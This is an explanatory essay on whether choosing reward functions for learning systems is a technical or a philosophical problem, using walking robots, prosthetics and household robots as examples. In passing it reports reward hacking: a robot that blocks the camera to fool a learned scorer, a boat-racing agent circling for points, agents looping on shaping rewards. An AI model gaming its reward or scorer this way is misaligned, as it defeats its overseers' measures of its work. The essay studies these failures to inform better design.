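# Is reward design a technical or a philosophical problem? Choosing what counts as good behaviour for learning systems

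## What a reward function is and what it must decide

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and poker, to run the cooling of data centres and to adjust language models. The program tries an action without being shown the right one and receives a number called a reward. Training then makes the kinds of behaviour that earned high rewards more frequent. The rule that produces the rewards is the reward function. Reward design means deciding what that rule should score, then writing the rule or training another program to do the scoring.

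Much of the method's appeal is that the designer does not need to know the solution. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer only has to be able to rate solutions, which is how a program could overtake the best human Go player in 2016. But rating solutions means deciding which ones are better, so the technical work begins to involve questions of value.

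### The training loop

At each step of training, the system is in some situation, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next situation. In chess, the situation is the position on the board and the action is a legal move. For a robot arm, the situation might be the positions and speeds of the joints plus a camera image, and the action might be an acceleration at each joint. For a language model, the situation is the user's prompt plus any text that has followed it so far, and the action is the next stretch of text.

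A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. For every situation, it gives the probability of each available action, and training searches for a policy that scores well. The available actions limit what the system can do, and the environment (physics, say, or the rules of chess) determines what happens after each one. Only the reward function specifies which outcomes are worth having.

### Return and discounting

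Training adjusts the system to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, rather than each reward separately. Later rewards usually count for less because the designer picks a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ.

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose a household robot has three steps left before its battery runs out. It can pick up two nearby toys, worth 4 points each, and then stand idle. Or it can take two steps to cross the room, which earns nothing, and use the third to mop up a spill worth 10 points.

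| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the toys | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Mop up the spill | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 × 0.81 = 8.1 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 |

The rewards are the same in both columns, but mopping has the higher return at γ = 0.9 and the toys have the higher return at γ = 0.5, with the switch at about 0.86. Designers often discount for a technical reason, to keep the sum finite when a task has no natural end, but whoever sets γ also decides how long the robot should wait for a larger reward. Roy gives a rule of thumb that the return covers roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and about 10 for γ = 0.9.

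Rewards and discounting can interact. WalkingLabs' *Reward Functions*, a teaching page, describes a small grid in which the system receives +1 for reaching a goal in the far corner, and then varies only the reward for each step. At −0.01 per step, shorter routes score higher. At +0.02 per step, with no time limit, the system may learn to circle near the goal and never enter it. Whether circling scores higher than entering the goal depends on the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0.99, an endless walk returns 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, twice the reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.9, it returns only 0.2, so entering a nearby goal is the better policy.

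Chance also usually affects how an action turns out, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes.

### A ranking of every policy

A reward function and a discount factor together rank every possible policy in an environment by expected return, with ties allowed. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) state this formally in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. The ranking exists before any training starts. Knox makes this point in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, by setting learning aside and looking only at the ranking.

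No designer has looked through that ranking. A three-by-three grid with a goal in one corner allows 4⁸ = 65,536 policies that pick one fixed move in each of the other eight cells, and a car or a chatbot has far more. The designer thinks of a few policies and writes a rule that ranks them sensibly, but the same rule also ranks all the policies the designer didn't think of.

Knox gives the example of a car that earns +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then crashes totals +3, while a car that stays parked totals 0, so the crash ranks higher. Presumably nobody who writes such a function prefers the crash, yet Knox reports that seven of the nine published self-driving reward functions that he and his colleagues could test this way ranked a drive that crashes halfway above staying parked.

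The relative sizes of the rewards also matter, not just their order. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which is a sensible order. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, which beats staying parked. With these numbers, setting off is the better choice until the chance of a crash reaches one in six. The three numbers therefore fix a level of acceptable risk, even if the designer never thought about it.

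The same goes for features that the designer leaves out, which get a weight of zero, exactly as if the designer had considered them and judged them worthless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (reward hacking means scoring highly in a way the designer did not want). A robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the reward function mentions only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the second job twice as much.

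Some omissions do less damage. If the function includes the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, it never ranks a worse job strictly above a better one, but it gives the robot no reason to touch the kitchen. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) lets a designer drop a quantity when the reward function already covers everything that causes it. This is reasonable, but the designer can be wrong about the causes.

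### Wanted, written, scored and pursued

Saying that a system has "a goal" that its designer gave it conflates four things: what the designer wants, what the designer writes, what the system is scored on and what the system comes to pursue. A company's wish for its driverless taxis to give comfortable rides, for example, is only the first of these.

A computer can't measure comfort directly, so the company writes a reward for something it can measure, perhaps a satisfaction score from passengers. In Shi and Knox's method, the designer keeps asking why each objective matters until the answers reach something basic, then finds a measurable proxy for it. "Drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort", which becomes a satisfaction score, and each step can lose part of what the designer meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) goes further and treats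 the written function only as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers write the function with certain situations in mind, so it is weaker evidence in others, such as on terrain that was missing from training.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tries to measure this gap by comparing a person's preferences among ways of behaving with the preferences that follow from a reward function. A weakness of this method is that it relies on stated preferences, which may not match what the person really believes.

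The score a system receives in training can differ from the one the designer wrote down. The company's rule rewards satisfaction, but the learning program receives whatever rating passengers tapped, including five stars from someone in a hurry to close the app. Sensors also fail, and a capable system might interfere with them or with the memory that holds the score. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which led the learned scoring program to give it credit.

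The reward function alone doesn't determine what the system learns to pursue, meaning what its learned policy reliably brings about, because training only keeps what happened to score well. If every training route ran through quiet streets, a policy of driving slowly and a policy of keeping passengers comfortable would earn the same ratings, but they would behave differently on a motorway. Training may also stop well short of the best policy available. Skalse and colleagues cite Half-Cheetah, a much-studied simulated runner, for which a later optimiser found a cartwheel that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Knox therefore defines "outer alignment" as a property of the problem set for the system, regardless of the solution the system learns.

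### Where the numbers come from

The oldest way to get a reward function is to write it by hand as a sum of terms, each with a weight that sets how much it counts. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists task progress, control cost (a penalty for the effort of moving) and smoothness as typical terms in control tasks. Knox collects published reward functions for driving, including a very short one for a car crossing an intersection with a blocked view. It subtracts 0.01 for every step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. It has no term for passenger comfort or for alarming other drivers.

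Some tasks, such as doing a good backflip, are hard to capture in a formula, even though most people can recognise success when they see it. Subramani and colleagues use the backflip as an example of a task suited to a reward model, which is a reward function that a program learns from judgements. Commonly, a person repeatedly compares two attempts and picks the better one, and the program adjusts its scores to predict those picks. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the usual assumption that the chance of a judge choosing attempt A over attempt B depends on the difference between their total scores, through a standard S-shaped curve. The chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when A leads by 2 points.

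Developers use reward models of this kind to train chatbots. They normally subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot drifts far from the version it started as, which stops it from giving absurd answers that score highly. They have to choose the weight of that penalty, so they still write part of the reward by hand.

When a result is plainly right or wrong, a program can check it. A game of Go gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and a mathematics problem can work the same way if the checker has the answer. WalkingLabs describes how GRPO, a training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses such checks. The model writes, say, eight answers to one problem, of which three are correct. The method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the spread, so with scores of 1 and 0 each correct answer gets about +1.3 and each wrong one about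 −0.8. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. Checking the final answer takes little compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it gives a clear proof the same score as muddled work that ends with the right number.

### Shaping and what is wanted in itself

A reward for the final result alone can be too rare to learn from. In a large maze with a reward of +1 at the exit and none elsewhere, an untrained agent may wander for thousands of steps without receiving any reward. Designers therefore add shaping, which is extra reward whose only purpose is to speed up learning.

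A system may learn to collect the extra reward instead of doing the task. Knox considers a grid in which every step towards the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0. Without discounting, a system can step back for 0, step forward for 1, and repeat this forever. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping prevents this. The designer gives each situation a score, for instance based on how close it is to the goal, and rewards the system by the change in score. A step forward then earns 1 and a step back loses 1, so going round in circles earns nothing (discounting needs a small correction) and the best policy is the same as it would be without the extra reward.

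Even small amounts of shaping outside that form can do real harm. Marklund and colleagues construct a world with three states: a waiting state that gives no reward, a means where the system loses 1 point per step, and an end that gives a large reward M. The system can reach the end only through the means, and after each visit to the end it goes back to waiting for a long time. Suppose the designer gives M/20 for each step at the means to encourage the system. If the system reaches the end once in a hundred steps, it gets about M/100 per step from the end, so it does better by staying at the means and collecting M/20 every step. By the original reward, it then loses a point on every step, which is the worst possible average. They chose this world because it is fragile, and their theorem covers only this case, but they expect similar trouble wherever the end is hard to revisit and the means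 is easy to stay in.

In practice, designers seldom separate shaping rewards from rewards for what they want in itself. Of 19 papers on self-driving that Knox and his colleagues reviewed, 13 used shaping. They examined eight of those 13 in detail, and none explicitly separated the two kinds of reward. One of the papers reviewed rewards the car for staying close to the centre of the lane. That could be a hint about how to avoid collisions, or part of what passengers and other drivers mean by good driving. The term looks the same in the code either way, and deciding which it is requires a view about what the driving is for.

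## Should speed, appearance or posture count? The example of a walking robot

Suppose an engineer wants to use rewards to train a two-legged robot to walk. The robot could stride or shuffle, lean forward or hold its torso upright, swing its arms or keep them still, and put its feet down softly or stamp. It could take longer steps with one leg than with the other, and go as fast as its motors allow or keep pace with a person beside it. All of these are walking, and the engineer takes a position on each of them, even if only by leaving it out of the reward function.

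### Two reward functions for the same robot

Robotics papers often list every reward term and its weight in an appendix. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 terms for teaching walking to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that many laboratories use. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 for the same robot. The table shows the terms most relevant to this section. A positive weight multiplies a score, and a negative weight multiplies a penalty.

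| Feature | Mestres and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | +1, rising to +3 during training | +2 |
| Not having fallen | +0.05 | +2 |
| Upright torso | +1.8 | −1 for tilting |
| Hips at a target height | +1 | −1 for deviating |
| Smooth control | −0.15 for abrupt changes | −0.005 for abrupt changes |
| Effort | −0.1 on the size of commands | −0.00001 on motor torque |
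| Left-right symmetry of the legs | +3 | no term |

Torque can matter despite its very small weight, because that weight multiplies squared torques, which can be large. In the column for Mestres and colleagues, the scores for speed, symmetry, uprightness and height all run from 0 to 1, so those four weights can be compared directly. By the end of training, a step with perfect symmetry earns 3 points, as much as a step at exactly the right speed, and a perfectly upright torso earns 1.8.

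The designer also chooses how quickly each score drops. In this example, the uprightness score falls to about 0.6 when the robot leans by 9 degrees, and the robot loses 0.7 points. With twice the tolerance, it would lose 0.2 points for the same lean.

Both functions give the most points for matching a commanded speed, with no extra points for going faster. Whoever gives the commands therefore decides how fast the robot should walk, within the range used in training (up to 0.8 metres per second forwards or sideways in the tests by Nie and colleagues). The reward function still sets how much missing that speed matters compared with leaning or lurching.

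Mestres and colleagues also treat posture as a limit. The robot's hips must stay at least 67 cm above the ground, it may lean no more than about 20 degrees sideways or 29 degrees forwards or backwards, and its weight must stay over its feet. If posture were only a term in the reward, the robot could make up for a stoop by matching its target speed more closely. A limit is meant to prevent this, so their method checks each training update and changes any update that would break the limits. Someone still has to decide how reliable the robot must be. Mestres and colleagues accept a one-in-ten chance that the humanoid will break the limits, and a one-in-twenty chance for a small drone that has to avoid obstacles.

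### Two gaits and two sets of weights

To see what the weights do, suppose two gaits have scores between 0 and 1 for speed, uprightness and smoothness. Gait A is fast but leans and jerks, while gait B is slower and steadier.

| Gait | Speed | Uprightness | Smoothness | Total with weights 3, 1, 1 | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

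Gait A scores higher with the first set of weights, and gait B with the second. If the other two weights stay at 1, the ranking changes when the weight on speed passes 2. Both gaits count as walking, so the meaning of "walk" doesn't determine which set of weights to use.

Equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on how the designer measures each feature. If the designer scores speed against a maximum twice as high, A's speed score drops to 0.5 and B's to 0.3. B then wins by 2.6 to 2.4 even with weights of 3, 1 and 1, although neither robot moves any differently.

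Knowing what the robot is for helps more. Speed should probably come first for a robot that carries parts across an empty warehouse at night, but probably not for one that fetches things on a hospital ward. The purpose rarely determines an exact number, though. Choosing 1.9 over 2.1 in this example means deciding whether B's extra steadiness is worth its lower speed, and knowing that the robot will work in a hospital isn't enough to decide that.

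An engineer might answer that uprightness and smoothness matter only because they prevent falls. In that case, the engineer could try many sets of weights in simulation and keep the one with the fewest falls per kilometre. This would work and would make the choice of weights almost entirely technical. Whether the engineer can use this method depends on why a feature counts.

### Why a feature might count

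The most common reason is that the feature helps with something else. Researchers have measured this for symmetry. Nie and colleagues trained the G1 in several ways, with the same settings throughout, and measured how far its velocity strayed from random commands. With a standard method, the average error was 16.43 cm per second, and the robot limped, taking 13 cm steps with one foot and 25 cm steps with the other. When they built symmetry into the network, so that a mirror-image situation always produced the mirror-image action, the error fell to 9.85 cm per second. A looser version, which only discouraged asymmetric responses during training, had an error of 13.91 cm per second. Symmetry earned no reward in any of these runs, so the robot followed its commands better without anyone having to count a limp as bad in itself.

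In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) also use symmetry as a training aid. They add mirrored copies of the robot's experience to its training data and make its joints hold their positions more stiffly. Together the two changes cut falls during training by 81 per cent, but it isn't clear how much of that came from symmetry. Robots may also learn symmetric gaits without being encouraged to. In *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind gave robots with between two and six legs the same simple rewards for standing, turning and walking. Several of them learned gaits that looked highly symmetric, although the rewards didn't include symmetry.

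Other features are part of what people mean by walking. A robot on its hands and knees could match the commanded speed and never fall, but most people would say it was crawling. Mestres and colleagues train crawling as a separate task, in which the hips and head must stay below 20 cm. They class the 67 cm minimum for walking as a safety limit, but it also rules out crawling, as well as a deep crouch at 50 cm that some people might still call walking. The designer has to choose where walking stops, because no measurement of the robot will show it, though the exact choice usually matters little.

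osrbot's *Design Notes* describes two faults in a small open-source walking project. In one, the robot went round in circles because the reward measured forward speed relative to the robot's own body, and a circling robot is always moving forward in that sense. The developer added a penalty for spinning. Everyone would agree that "walk forward" didn't mean circling, so this fix needed no view about good walking. The other fault was a limp, which the developer addressed with a penalty, weighted −1, on differences between the knees. A limping robot does walk, so this penalty needs some other reason.

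A feature can also count because it affects people nearby. Earlier experiments, which *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) summarises, found that people want more room and feel less comfortable as a robot gets faster. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) compared two programs for steering a mobile robot past pedestrians (159 and 160 samples) with a human operator driving it at 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second (79 samples each). Pedestrians rated their comfort, the smoothness of the movement, the distance and the speed. The operators' driving had some quality that affected comfort and that the programs didn't fully reproduce. Neither speed nor closest distance accounted for this quality, and until someone identifies it, designers can't write a reward term for it.

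A slower robot isn't always better for the people walking with it. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), a humanoid robot walked with older people, and some of them found it too slow in certain conditions. The researchers suggest that these participants saw the robot more as a companion than as a support. Some also wanted to adjust its speed themselves. The participants were mostly women with an interest in research, and an operator controlled the robot over short distances, so the findings can't be generalised much to older people as a whole. But even in this small group, there may be no single speed that everyone finds comfortable.

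How a robot walks matters too. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, a review from 2025, describes an experiment in which 47 French and 22 Japanese people watched videos of the humanoid robot WABIAN-2R. The robot walked in a happy or sad way, with the emotion expressed naturally or exaggerated. Viewers rated how human, eerie and attractive it seemed and whether they would accept it in a workplace. They found moderately humanlike movement the eeriest. The Japanese viewers preferred naturally expressed emotion, while the French viewers showed no preference. Attractiveness predicted acceptance at work better than eeriness did.

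The study used video of one robot, and 22 people are too few to represent Japan. Still, the result complicates rewarding human-likeness, because a robot could become eerier on the way to becoming more humanlike. Slowing the robot down to reassure people may not make it less eerie. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) compared a G1 with people at 28 speeds and found that the robot's gait was least like a human's when it walked slowly.

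Finally, a feature may count only as a matter of taste. *SSR* (2026), another paper on humanoid walking, groups its reward terms and gives "style" a weight of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for locomotion and 0.25 for where the feet land. Taste and comfort overlap, and the Japanese viewers' preference could be either. One way to tell them apart is to ask what people lose when they don't get what they prefer. A viewer who would have liked more arm swing loses very little compared with a pedestrian who steps into the road to avoid a lurching robot.

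An upright torso can count for all of these reasons at once, but the reward function has only one weight for it. A simulation can estimate how much an upright torso reduces falls, but not how much more weight to add because visitors find a stooping robot unpleasant.

### "Natural" walking and the prosthetic leg

Roboticists often say they want a "natural" gait. The word can mean that the gait looks human, is symmetric, takes little effort or suits the walker's body. A healthy person's gait usually has all of these qualities together, but the gait of someone with one artificial leg does not.

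*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which 425 teams trained a simulated person with a prosthetic right leg to walk at changing speeds and in changing directions. Each step earned 10 points, minus the squared errors in velocity and a penalty for muscle effort. The organisers added the effort penalty to keep the movement as natural as possible.

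The penalty was only 0.001 times the sum of the squared activations of the model's 19 muscles, with each activation between 0 and 1. Even a model that fully tensed every muscle at every step would lose 0.019 of the 10 points available per step, or 19 of 10,000 over a full run. The winning team beat the runner-up by 31 points. So it is not surprising that the winners' early attempts produced models that walked sideways like crabs, bumped along or dragged a leg, all for nearly the same reward. The team had a practical reason to avoid these gaits, because models that used them tended to fall when the commanded speed changed. On a course with one constant speed, dragging a leg might have been good enough.

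Symmetry also loses part of its technical justification here. Nie and colleagues derive their method from the symmetry of the robot's body. If mirrored actions in mirrored situations lead to mirrored results and equal rewards, then the best response to a mirrored situation is the mirrored action. The simulated person in the competition had 11 muscles on the left side and 8 on the right, so mirrored actions would not lead to mirrored results. A symmetric gait could still be best for such a body, but the derivation gives no reason to think so.

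*Generative GaitNet* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2022) simulates people with weak or shortened muscles and legs of different lengths. It rewards a steady head, the desired stride and speed, and low effort, but not symmetry, so the simulated people can limp when their physical condition causes it. This is the better design for predicting how a patient will walk, since a symmetry term would hide what the researchers want to find out.

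Choosing a reward is harder for a device that a person wears, because the designer also has to decide what would be good for the wearer. *Impact of a Lower Limb Exosuit Anchor Points on Energetics and Biomechanics* (2025), a study of a soft suit that assists the legs, notes that a more symmetrical gait is not guaranteed to save energy for neurological patients, since studies of ankle suits have found conflicting results. If the goal is to save energy, the designer should reward low energy use directly and let symmetry follow if it helps.

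Suppose, though, that standing on the artificial leg hurts, so its user spends less time on it in each stride. A controller with a large weight on symmetry would push the user back onto the painful leg. A therapist might defend the controller by saying that an uneven gait could damage the healthy knee over the years. A long enough study could settle how much damage to expect. The user and the therapist could still reasonably disagree about how much pain now is worth a lower risk of knee trouble later.

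Researchers who work on wearable devices have noticed the difficulty. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey of powered leg supports, lists energy use, muscle activity, heart rate and the user's preference as possible objectives, and describes the quality of assistance as hard to write down as a formula. One response is to let wearers choose. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), people walked with a powered hip support and chose between two settings over 20 rounds, while a program learned what they liked. The researchers then checked the result by measuring energy use, heart rate and muscle activity. If a wearer had preferred a setting that took more energy, the researchers would have had to decide whether preference or energy use counted as success.

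When people are asked whether a gait feels natural, some of what they call natural may be what they have got used to. *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025) reports a small pilot study in which a robotic device guided people's legs through different walking patterns, one of them personalised. Participants didn't find the personalised pattern significantly more comfortable or natural overall, and they reported more physical strain with it than with a comparison pattern. However, they rated their third trial as more natural than their first, and closer to their own way of walking.

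### Which terms are only engineering aids

Many engineers would say that all this reads too much into a list of weights. In their view, most reward terms are there to make training work, and nobody means them as a theory of good walking. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) supports this view well. Reward functions for humanoid walking often have more than 20 terms, but the one in this paper has fewer than 10. The researchers add a term only when training needs it, and say they don't want to enforce a particular style. Their robots still learned to walk on rough ground and recover from pushes after 15 minutes of training on one graphics card.

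The robot company Menlo reports in its notes on reward design for a robot called Asimov that changing the reward was not enough to get the robot walking outside simulation. Menlo also needed better models of the robot's motors, timing and sensors.

Many reward terms serve a technical purpose. Limits on the joints keep the robot from damaging itself, and a small reward for each moment without a fall gives an untrained robot something to learn from. Menlo penalises forces on the feet above about 350 newtons, partly to protect the hardware. An engineer can test terms like these by changing their weights and seeing whether the robot falls less, breaks less or learns faster. A symmetry term can be tested the same way if its only purpose is to speed up training on a robot with two identical legs.

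Even these terms can affect the finished gait. A penalty on abrupt commands, for instance, can change which behaviour is optimal, unlike the kind of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless. It makes the robot move smoothly, but it also applies when the robot has to stop suddenly because a child has run in front of it. An engineer can measure how much longer the robot takes to stop, but someone must still decide how much longer is acceptable.

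The reply is weaker for a reward term that favours an upright torso, because an upright torso prevents falls but also affects how people see the robot. The reply fails for terms that serve comfort or style, or that define what counts as walking. It also fails for symmetry in a prosthesis, where the user bears the consequences.

Designers who write a short reward function still apply some of their own standards when they look at the result. Seo and colleagues count their robots' natural movement as a success, although no term in the reward measures naturalness. They also mirror their training data to encourage a symmetric walk, and mention faster learning as a further benefit. In the prosthetics competition, some teams trained a batch of models and picked a few by hand for further training. osrbot's developer saw a limp and added a penalty for uneven knees to get rid of it.

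Roboticists seem to discuss such choices mostly in engineering terms. In *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, Cheon and Su analysed interviews with 27 pioneers of humanoid robotics and found very little mention of values or ethics. The interviews came from an oral history project about people's careers, so the pioneers may have had views that nobody asked about, and such interviews can't show what went into any particular reward function. Safety was the value the pioneers discussed most, and to many of them it meant that a robot should not physically hurt the people around it, a standard that a robot could meet while still frightening them.

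## The argument that reward design is partly philosophical, premise by premise

Engineers who say reward design is hard can mean different things. Their robot may fail to learn what they asked for, they may be unable to say exactly what they are asking for, or they may know what each person in the building wants but not whose wishes should come first. Only some of these problems could be philosophical, so it helps to separate them before looking at the argument.

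### Technical, conceptual and ethical difficulties

Designers of a kitchen-cleaning robot have a technical problem when they agree on which behaviours are better but can't get the robot to learn that ranking. For example, they might all want grease off the hob, but the robot's camera can't tell grease from a reflection. A better camera or more training would help, and the designers don't need to work out what counts as a clean hob.

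A conceptual difficulty is a difficulty in saying what a word covers. A stained wooden chopping board can be safe to eat from, while a spotless one can carry salmonella, and people might disagree about which is clean. A designer faces the same difficulty with "harm" and has to decide, for example, whether frightening someone counts.

A difficulty is ethical when it involves deciding what matters more, and to whom. A household robot with ten minutes before dinner can scrub the oven, as the cook wants, or stay quiet so that a baby can sleep in the next room. The family may agree on what "clean" and "quiet" mean and still disagree about what the robot should do.

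One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the question would remain if the designers had unlimited data, unlimited computing power and a perfect learner, meaning a program that finds the highest-scoring policy for any reward function and predicts all of that policy's consequences. The problem with the grease would disappear. The program could also forecast how long the baby would cry and how annoyed the cook would be, but someone would still have to say how much annoyance an hour's sleep is worth. Conceptual questions fall in between. The designers would know how everyone uses the word "clean", which would settle the question where nearly everyone agrees. Where people are split, as they might be over the bleach, the designers would still have to choose.

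*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) isolates the ethical difficulty in a similar way. It discusses three philosophical problems facing anyone who hopes that a very capable machine will learn human values. The first is whether any system can learn its final values, meaning those it holds for their own sake. The second is how to tell what a system values from its physical or computational states. The third is which values the machine should learn. The paper introduces this problem by supposing that people could confidently get the machine to learn any values they wanted, and the question clearly remains under that supposition.

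Most real difficulties in reward design are partly technical and partly philosophical. Roy ends a largely technical thesis by saying that reward specification also has "an ethical and psychological component", and gives three reasons why it will stay hard. One is that objectives differ in kind as well as in weight. For example, "be on time" allows some tolerance, but "do not kill" does not. Even rights can have exceptions that a society accepts, as when a government takes someone's land for a bridge or a power line that will benefit millions. Roy thinks that an agent would need to know a great deal about human cultures and values to recognise such cases. Unlimited data could teach it which exceptions societies accept, but whether the landowner was treated fairly is a further question.

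Roy also points out that designers often can't measure what they want. It is easy to ask for a program that plays a game "in an entertaining manner", but no instrument measures entertainment, and players disagree about what is entertaining. Designers therefore use proxies, and the program exploits the mismatch between the proxies and the goal, much as companies find loopholes in tax law. A perfect learner with unlimited data could predict how much each player would enjoy each game, which would remove most of the mismatch, but it still couldn't determine which players the program should please.

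His remaining reason is that users are often unsure what they want, and change their minds. A perfect learner could foresee that a player who asks for hard games this month will ask for easy ones next month. The designer would still have to decide whether to serve the present wish or the later one. This choice hardly matters with a game, but it does with the artificial leg discussed earlier, whose user might accept a risk to the healthy knee at 40 and regret it at 60.

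### The argument

With these difficulties apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. A reward function ranks all the behaviours open to the learner.
2. The name of a task does not fix that ranking.
3. Facts about the machine and its surroundings do not fix it either.
4. What fixes it is a judgement of value, on which informed people can differ.
5. So reward design includes a problem that technical means alone do not solve.

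Given a discount factor, a reward function ranks every behaviour. This is a mathematical point that hardly anyone disputes. The designer can't be sure which part of the ranking will matter, because training often stops short of the best policy. An engineer could object that training looks only for the top of the ranking, so most of the rest is irrelevant, such as the order of two ways of falling over. But even a designer who cares only about the top has to choose which behaviour goes there.

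### How much a client's instruction settles

The kitchen robot comes from a dispute over whether maximising a single reward could be enough to produce intelligence, as Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton had proposed. In their example, a robot that maximises "cleanliness" would need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to recall where they go, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents.

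Glukhov considers the obvious fix of putting suitable limits into the reward function or the kitchen. He accepts that this can be done, but says that an intelligent human has to supply the limits and keep checking them. If the family gets a parakeet or has a child, someone must check that the old limits still work or write new ones. The designer also has to spell out the goal itself, since "cleanliness" covers floors, the oven, work surfaces, wine glasses and smells, which compete with one another when time is short.

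The thought experiment of the murderous robot shows that a score for cleanliness alone leaves out most of what the family wants. But nobody in the family disagrees about whether the robot should kill the children. Once someone has noticed the gap, the remaining work is conceptual and technical, because it consists of describing the forbidden behaviour and making sure that the robot avoids it. The robot with ten minutes to spare is a less dramatic example, but it supports the ethical premise better because sensible people could disagree about what it should do.

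Glukhov also overstates the case when he says that a robot must know beforehand what it must not do. A robot can practise in simulation, where breaking plates does no damage. But someone still has to mark a broken plate as bad, which is enough for the argument.

A practical engineer will say that clients never give only the name of a task. A client who orders a kitchen robot can ask for the floor to be washed daily, the glasses to be free of marks, and no noise after nine in the evening. Safety standards, the law and ordinary understanding add further requirements. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly to collect points, without finishing the race. As with the walking robot that went round in circles, the name of the task was enough to show that this behaviour was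 wrong.

For narrow tasks, this objection succeeds. The rules of Go define a win, and a reward for winning alone treats a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty, as the rules do. A robot that moves crates at night may be specified so fully that nobody cares about the remaining choices. Even here, the task's name alone doesn't fix the ranking, but together with the contract and common sense it fixes enough for the engineer to design the reward.

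In other cases, the instructions don't determine which behaviour is better. Both gaits in the earlier example counted as walking, and only the choice of weights ranked one above the other. A longer specification would have helped, but whoever wrote it would have had to choose between speed and steadiness. If the client wrote it, some of the decisions would pass from the engineer to the client.

Instructions also carry less authority over people who didn't give them. A client can decide how shiny the glasses should be, but can't decide for the neighbours how much noise they should put up with. Gabriel asks what an agent should do when the person instructing it lacks important information, reasons badly or wants help with something harmful. A designer who answers "whatever the client says" has taken a position on that question.

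### Whether facts settle it, and Rudner's argument about error

When instructions don't settle a choice, an engineer may hope to measure the answer. For example, they could choose a robot's weights by counting falls per kilometre, as suggested earlier. This works well, but only after someone has decided that falls are what matters.

Gabriel makes the general point using the distinction between facts and values, which is common in modern philosophy. Studying what is the case doesn't by itself show what ought to be the case. He includes facts about what people do and believe, because people could be mistaken. A survey may find that 80 per cent of visitors want robots to give way to doctors before patients. To base a reward function on that finding, the designer also needs the claim that the robot ought to do what most visitors want.

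Richard Rudner, a philosopher of science, argued that technical work itself involves value judgements. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the observation that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A scientist should want stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a poisoning is morally more serious. Chemistry alone doesn't supply that moral judgement.

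Rudner notes that statisticians commonly use a 5 per cent level of significance, which means being willing to make a certain kind of mistake one time in twenty. He quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. He also wonders what probability the scientists of the Manhattan Project demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

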